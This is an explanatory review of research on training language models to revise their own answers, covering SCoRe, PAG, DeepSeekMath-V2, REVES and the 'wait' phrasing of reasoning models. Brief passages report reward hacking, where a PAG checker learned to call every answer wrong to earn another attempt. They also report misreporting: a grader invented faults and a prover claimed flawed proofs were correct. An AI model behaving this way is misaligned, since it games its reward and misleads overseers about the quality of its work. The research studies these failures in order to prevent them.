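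### How SCoRe rewards a better revision

Kumar and colleagues designed SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) to discourage a model from repeating its first answer. The model writes a first answer and a revised answer to each problem x, and a program compares both with the known answer. The first answer receives reward r₁ and the revised answer receives r₂, each 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

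In Stage I, only the revised answer earns a reward. A penalty holds the first answer close to what the base model π₀ would write, so training maximises the average of

r₂ − β KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

The penalty's strength, β, was 0.1 for maths. Because the first answer can hardly change, the model can raise its reward only by revising better.

Stage II starts from this model, relaxes the penalty and rewards both answers. It also adds a bonus for the change between them:

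r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), with α = 10

There are four possible outcomes:

| First answer | Revised answer | Bonus | Reward for the revised answer, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 10 × (1 − 0) = +10 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 10 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 × (0 − 0) = 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 × (0 − 1) = −10 | −10 |

The reward for a correct revision is 11 higher than for an incorrect one, whether or not the first answer was correct. Without the bonus, the difference would be only 1, and the revision would count for much less in training.

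SCoRe gives the largest reward to a right answer that follows a wrong one. To avoid encouraging deliberate mistakes, it credits each answer only with its own reward. The bonus for a correction therefore affects how the model revises, while the first answer is rewarded only for being right.

In one example, the trained model corrected its own answer to a remainder problem. The problem asks for the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The model correctly replaced the product with 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but gave the remainder as 1. In its revision, it replaced the 8 with 1, its remainder on division by 7, which left 4 × 6 × 1 = 24 and the correct remainder of 3.

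### What SCoRe gained

SCoRe did better than paired fine-tuning on both main tests. The fix and break rates in the table follow from the published results.

| Test and training | First answer | Revised answer | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, none | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| MATH, pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| HumanEval, none | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
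| HumanEval, pairs | 56.1% | 54.3% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 5.8% |

The paper also reports that SCoRe fixed 5.8% of the 500 MATH problems, or 29 problems. Its first answer was wrong on 200 problems, so it corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers (29/200).

On MATH, self-correction lowered the untrained model's score by 11.2 points and raised SCoRe's by 4.4, which Kumar and colleagues describe as a 15.6-point improvement. Most of that improvement comes from making fewer right answers wrong. SCoRe fixed only two more problems than paired fine-tuning did, but it changed 7 right answers to wrong ones instead of 18.

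Better first answers account for much of the rest. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers raised first-answer accuracy on MATH to 61.8%, only 2.6 points below SCoRe's revised answers. The HumanEval result is better evidence of correction, because SCoRe's first answers were slightly worse than the untrained model's and revision added 12.2 points.

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the method and measured the effect on MATH.

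| Version | First answer | Revised answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Training on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Leaving out either Stage I or the bonus cut the gain from revision roughly in half. These differences amount to about ten problems, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

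SCoRe also did well with a fixed budget of 32 solutions per problem. Voting among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. Revision is therefore a good use of the budget for a SCoRe-trained model, but these results do not show how well voting would have worked with the model trained on single answers, which started out slightly more accurate.

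Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision. When they let it continue for up to ten attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off. The revision prompt begins "There might be an error in the solution above", which hints at a mistake without revealing whether the answer is wrong. A different prompt might lead the model to change more or fewer answers. Training also needs a program that can mark answers, so the method does not extend easily to essays or advice.

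### Learning when to revise

SCoRe has the model revise every answer, so the model must also learn to repeat the correct ones unchanged. Two methods from 2025 train a model to first decide whether an answer needs revision.

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ReVISE*, had the model end each answer with one of two tokens, one that stops the text and one that begins a revision. They first used DPO combined with SFT to train the model to stop after right answers and continue after wrong ones. They then trained it to follow a wrong answer with a correct solution. Llama-3.2-1B reached 28.1% accuracy on GSM8K with this two-stage training, but only 22.6% when it was taught both skills at once.

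With five sampled answers per question, ReVISE reached 32.8% on GSM8K, compared with 29.9% for the best competing form of fine-tuning. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, it reached 37.6%, compared with 35.6%. But a ReVISE answer can include a revision as well as a first attempt, so ReVISE may use more computation for the same number of answers. ReVISE also gave more weight in the vote to answers the model was confident about.

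Lee and colleagues tested whether the model was using its first answer by comparing revising with starting again whenever the model chose to continue. Revising was more accurate on both GSM8K and MATH. However, the fresh answers involved random sampling, while the revisions always used the most likely next token, which may have given revision an advantage.

In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had the model check its answer in writing and revise it only if it found an error. Training rewarded the model separately for giving a right answer and for correctly judging that answer. They also built their own version of SCoRe because Google's code was not public. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

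| Training | First answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 52.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, two answers | 62.1% | 64.0% |
| SCoRe | 61.9% | 63.9% |
| PAG | 62.2% | 65.2% |

In this test, SCoRe's extra stage and bonus brought little advantage over plain training on two answers. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SCoRe's average final score on four maths tests was only half a point higher. Differences between the two versions of SCoRe could partly explain the weaker result, but it still suggests that the original gains may depend on the model or the training set-up.

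PAG improved the model's ability to check its answers far more than it improved the final answers. Before training, the small model recognised 4.4% of its wrong answers as wrong. Afterwards, it recognised 65.8% of its wrong answers and accepted 91.2% of its right ones. This improvement depended on rewarding each check only for whether its verdict was correct. When the check was also rewarded for a successful revision, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because that always gave it another attempt.

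Jiang and colleagues also report that self-correction greatly reduces computation. On MATH500, a vote among eight solutions that had each gone through one round of checking and correction was more accurate than a vote among 32 independent solutions. This comparison doesn't count the text the model writes for its checks, but the difference is large enough to suggest a real advantage for this small model.

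### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

A proof has no final number that a program can check against an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one model to grade proofs, then used its grades to train another model to write proofs and assess the proofs it writes.

Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for a fatal flaw, and the grading model learned to predict these scores. But the grader could give the right score while inventing faults, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real. With the checker's help, the average quality of the grader's critiques, as judged by the checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the grader's scores stayed just as accurate.

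Before it learned to assess its work, the proof writer tended to declare its proofs correct even when the grader could easily find flaws. The researchers then had it follow each proof with a critique and a score s′. If s is the grader's score for the proof and m is the quality of the critique, the reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

The table shows the result when a critique that gives the right score is also of perfect quality.

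| Proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| Complete | 0 | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A model that cannot solve a problem therefore gets a higher reward for identifying the flaw in its attempt than for claiming success. It gets the highest reward for finding and fixing the flaw before it finishes.

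On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, proof scores rose substantially as the limit on successive attempts increased from one to eight. The grader that had supplied the training reward also scored these proofs, so some of the rise could reflect its biases. Human experts marked the system's contest solutions. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest in which the best human score was 90.

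These contest scores came from a much larger search. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 assessments of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The researchers did not compare this with using the same computation to generate new proofs. Attempts at hard problems often reached the model's 128,000-token limit, so further rounds gave it more room to finish as well as a chance to correct itself.

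### Newer training and equal budgets

Models get little practice at correction during training. SCoRe faced this problem, and several newer methods also address it. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning rarely produces examples of a wrong answer followed by a right one. Its method creates more of these examples by pairing separate attempts, and trains the model to correct itself within a single output, much as reasoning models do.

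Self-correction also depends on how training divides credit between the answers. In *Learning to Correct* (2026), scoring each attempt separately improved first answers but worsened later ones, and reweighting the scores strengthened correction. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to turn charts into code, begins by rewarding only revisions of a shared first attempt, much like Stage I of SCoRe.

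Some of these methods make each round of revision more useful. *SRPO* (2026) reports an average gain of 1.8% per round, compared with 1.2% after GRPO and 0.9% after SFT. These figures don't show whether the extra rounds work better than fresh attempts.

*REVES* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. The method collects runs in which the model eventually reached a right answer and turns the earlier answers into exercises, in which the model either revises an answer or judges whether it is correct. The model trains on each exercise separately, so it isn't rewarded for the wrong answers along the way. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, where public tests supplied feedback during revision.

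| Training | One program | Repeated revision | Best of several independent programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 18.0% | 23.0% | 27.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, several answers | 19.4% | 25.5% | 28.7% |
| PAG | 19.5% | 25.7% | 30.4% |
| REVES | 18.9% | 29.5% | 29.3% |

After the three other kinds of training, revision did clearly worse than independent programs. After REVES training, revision did about as well as independent programs, but the best result in the table comes from independent programs by the PAG model. A search that mixed fresh attempts with revisions did slightly better, reaching 31.0% with the REVES model.

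The maths results show how much REVES relies on stopping at the right time. In one condition, an oracle label ended revision as soon as an answer was right. In the other, the software used the model's confidence to choose when to stop and which answer to keep. Both conditions allowed up to four attempts.

| Test | First answer | Oracle label | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.9% | 25.9% | 19.6% |
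| AIME 2025 | 9.3% | 22.3% | 15.1% |
| MATH500 | 76.8% | 85.6% | 76.2% |

Without the label, the model kept less than half of the gain on each AIME exam and lost all of it on MATH500, where most first answers were already right. The model had become better at producing right answers than at recognising them. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a related limit. Training models on their own revisions helped only those that corrected more answers than they made wrong, and a model with 1 billion weights benefited much less than larger ones.

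The models that ReVISE, PAG and REVES trained have at most 8 billion weights, so larger models might learn more from the same methods. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to about 235 billion weights but did not train them to revise. With three models of 8 billion to about 120 billion weights, 53.8% of runs settled within the first four rounds into a group of similar answers that later rounds rarely left. At least some of these groups contained only wrong answers to problems that the same model had solved in another run.

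Switching between two models during revision made this 21.2 points less common. It also solved 3.3 percentage points more problems than independent attempts with the same computation, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The software would still need a way to pick out the right answer. The improvement also came from using a second model, which is a form of outside help.

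## Do reasoning models correct themselves while they think?

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "Wait" and "let me double-check" in their long chains of thought. If these phrases mark real corrections, the models are correcting themselves within one answer, whereas SCoRe trained a model to do so over two attempts.

### How rewards for right answers led to "Wait"

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, one of the first open reasoning models. The developers started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped SFT. Training used GRPO and repeated these steps:

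- The model writes 16 answers to a question, each with its reasoning first and its final answer in a set place.
- A program rewards a right final answer and the correct layout. It ignores what the reasoning says.
- GRPO adjusts the weights to favour the higher-scoring answers.

During training, the model's answers grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The word "wait" suddenly became more common. In one chain of thought, the model stopped partway through solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek presents this as a sign that the model had learned to reflect without being taught how.

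The word's increasing frequency does not show that it helps, because GRPO gives every token in a successful answer the same credit and so can also reinforce habits that merely accompany success.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Aha" and "wait" on maths problems before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

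*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models without the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 models still almost never wrote it. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning chains began using it. In OLMo-3, whose training history is public, the word was rare until mid-training, a stage after pretraining whose data included reasoning chains. Its frequency then rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens, and reinforcement learning later raised it to about 12.7.

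Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to write it 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens, then trained the model with GRPO. Afterwards, the word did not appear in a sample of three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The newer Qwen3.8-27B writes it only 0.9 times per 1,000 tokens and scores 96.4% on MATH500. Models can reflect without using the word, so these counts are better evidence of where it comes from than of how often models correct themselves.

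### What happens after the first candidate answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how reflection affects the answer. They collected 3,427 outputs from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. A language model read each chain of thought and marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and a program checked whether each candidate was right. They counted any text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. In a sample of 100 outputs, people judged 94% of the marked candidates to be reasonable.

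More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer they started with. Usually, less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The table gives averages over the five tests, and its last column shows the net gain from reflection as a share of the errors in the first candidate answers.

| Model | First candidate | Final answer | Tokens spent on reflection | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
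| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 30% | 14% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 41% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 29% | 19% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 25% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 21% | 15% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 20% | 11% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 17% | 7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 15% | 8% |

Kang and colleagues report that reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. They conclude that the result depends largely on the first try. The token averages in their table give a somewhat lower range for the share of tokens spent on reflections.

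Reflection looks more useful in the last column than in the 2% figure. Most reflections follow a candidate that is already right, so they have nothing to fix. Qwen3-8B improved from 92.2% to 97.4% on MATH500, which removes two-thirds of its errors. But some of those errors may have been correct answers marked wrong. If about 6% of candidates are marked incorrectly, that could account for much of the 5-point gap.

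The models also reflected more on easier problems, where they had less to gain from it. Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.9 candidate answers per problem on MATH500, but 3.7 on the much harder AIME 2025.

### What models learn from reflective chains

Fine-tuning on long, reflective chains improves a model even though the reflections rarely change an answer. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took correct chains in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six datasets by cutting every chain after its first candidate answer, then after its second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the original model write a final answer from each cut. Each dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest chains covered about half as many problems as the one with the shortest.

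Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on each dataset. With chains from Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 4.05 points higher when the chains were cut at the sixth candidate answer instead of the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for 0.3. With chains from DeepSeek-R1, the gain was 3.8 points and reflection accounted for 1.15 of them, so the split depends partly on where the chains come from. They suggest that the model sees several routes to the same answer in the reflections, which helps it solve new problems on the first try.

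These chains mostly repeated a right answer, so they contained few corrections to learn from. In a second experiment, the team varied the share of chains that corrected a wrong answer from 0% to 100%. Accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points, with no clear trend. After a wrong candidate answer, the next one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time, whatever the mix.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after this training and found that its first answers had improved by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection had increased by 0.1 points.

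### Stopping the chain early

If most reflections only confirm an answer, software could save tokens by cutting them off. Kang and colleagues trained one small model to detect when a candidate answer appears and another to predict from the question whether reflection might help. Their software stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, or at its third if the second model predicted that reflection might help. This saved 24.5% of tokens but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points, from 84.7% to 81.8%, which means nearly a fifth more wrong answers. Always stopping at the first candidate saved 29.9% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

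A less drastic method lets the model keep reasoning but removes some of its checks. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied reflections that only affirm what the model has just written. They found that a model is less certain when starting one of these than when starting other reflections. In one example, a model wrote "Wait" partway through a counting problem, but in three of four reruns from the same point it went straight on calculating.

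The researchers therefore blocked the word "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability. Without further training, this shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% and kept accuracy about the same. The model could still write "wait" when it gave the word a high probability, which may be why this reduced accuracy less than stopping at a candidate did.

### Errors repaired before the first candidate

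*First Try Matters* doesn't capture corrections that a model makes before its first candidate answer, where between 59% and 85% of the tokens in the table above fall. Kang and colleagues would count an answer corrected this way as a good first try.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of repair directly. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then planted an error in them, such as a changed number or division in place of multiplication, and the first model continued as if it had written the altered text itself.

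In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated $15 an hour, then noted that the multiplier in the problem was 1.2 and corrected the figure to $12. The table shows accuracy with and without a planted error. Only R1 and QwQ are reasoning models.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K with error | MATH500 | MATH500 with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
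| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |

R1 recovered almost completely. QwQ lost more than 20 points on each test even when it continued its own text, and its GSM8K score fell to 24.0% when it continued another model's. Silver and colleagues warn that the errors they tested may be unusually easy to catch, since a model would be unlikely to make many of them itself. A contradiction with the question, as in Eliza's case, also shows up as soon as the model rereads the question.

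Models find it much harder to correct a wrong answer at the end of a convincing solution. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a model's own correct solution to an AIME problem and removed the sentences that gave the answer. They changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it still appeared in the working, then placed this text at the start of a new chain. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 94.8% of the time with the correct version and 28.5% with the altered one. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. Both results are compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding, because the inserted text resembles a finished candidate.

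Kou and colleagues also planted arithmetic errors in OLMo-3's working. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences of 47.1% of the errors before reinforcement learning and 73.7% afterwards. It also wrote the word more often after correct steps, with the rate rising from 19.9% to 25.4%. The word is therefore a real but unreliable sign that the model has noticed an error, and this test did not record whether the model fixed it.

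Reasoning models sometimes make gradual progress before the final answer. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) describes cutting off reasoning chains from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B about every 1,000 tokens and asking for an answer. In chains that ended correctly, the chance of a right answer generally rose, with occasional reversals. Some rise was almost certain because these chains were selected for ending correctly, so the reversals are more informative.

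### Pretraining on mistakes and their corrections

People usually delete their mistakes before publishing, so ordinary pretraining data contain few examples of an error followed by its correction. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding such examples. They trained small models from scratch on artificial school maths problems, in which each step calculates one quantity from others. To create a mistake and its correction, a program began a step whose inputs were not yet known, added a token that meant "go back", and then wrote a valid step.

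On one set of hard problems, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free data to 94% when the program inserted mistakes at a rate of 50%. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one trained with mistakes saw fewer problems. Excluding the mistakes from the loss was unnecessary.

The trained model rarely imitated the mistakes in its training text, which had been a worry with chain of hindsight. When that text contained mistakes at a rate of 20%, the model backtracked fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. A valid step was still more likely than a mistake at each point, so the model usually wrote a valid step.

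Ye and colleagues also tried training the model on error-free data and adding a detector that read the model's internal states. When the detector found a mistake, the software discarded the step and had the model write another. This raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%. The detector was right 99% of the time overall, but the underlying signal revealed only about 60% of the mistakes the model made.

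A model that had seen only error-free solutions did not learn to correct mistakes when a small set of added weights was fine-tuned on the same examples. It did learn when all its weights were retrained, which took about as much compute as pretraining. This may help explain why Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning on corrective chains had so little effect, and it fits the finding that OLMo-3 acquired "wait" in mid-training. However, the artificial problems had only one main kind of mistake, and a program could always supply the right correction.

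### Can further thinking make an answer worse?

In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that the solutions a reasoning model writes after its first one do more harm than good. On AIME 2025, excluding problems where the first and later solutions were both right, Qwen3-8B went from right to wrong in 15.5% of cases and from wrong to right in 5.4%. Kang and colleagues found that reflection raised the same model's score on that exam by 2.9 points.

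The two studies may measure different things. Kang and colleagues looked at the final answer, and a model can write a bad later solution but still return to its first. The studies agree that models rarely correct a wrong first solution. In Jiang and colleagues' figures, later solutions fixed about 6% of them.

They also inserted text that signalled an early error to see how Qwen3-8B responded. During its first solution, the model actually corrected the error 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, it reworded the text but kept the faulty logic in 64.2% of cases and refused to make a correction in 31.1%. This fits the planted-error results, in which models repaired mistakes much more easily before settling on an answer.

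d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in a chain, using GPT-4o as the judge. Only 6.31% of more than a million chains contained one. On maths, a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model was right in 14.4% of chains with a change and 32.7% of those without. A gap of about 8 points remained after they controlled for the problem. A model may change course because its attempt is already failing, though, so the change need not be what made the answer wrong.

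Results that rely on a language model to judge the chain of thought also call for caution. Kou and colleagues had people label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. The share of real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% according to the human labels, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to one of two language-model judges.

### Does a separate review still help?

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also queried their small Qwen model a second time with the added words "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. From their counts, the second pass fixed 23.3% of wrong answers and broke 22.8% of right ones. At those rates, it would lower the accuracy of any model that started above about 51%, as most current reasoning models do on this test.

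Models that reason at length usually gain much less from a review. In the tests described earlier, the Gemini Pro models gained little on general reasoning and expert questions, and DeepSeek-R1 barely improved on multiple-choice maths. Self-Refine made R1 less accurate on puzzles and maths exams.

Olympiad proofs are the main exception, but part of the benefit there came from having more tokens for reasoning. Researchers would have to compare a review with the same number of extra tokens in the original chain to separate this effect from the benefit of finding errors. They could also plant errors to test whether a model finds mistakes during review that it missed in the chain, but this test is largely limited to open models because researchers can't edit the start of an answer in many closed ones.
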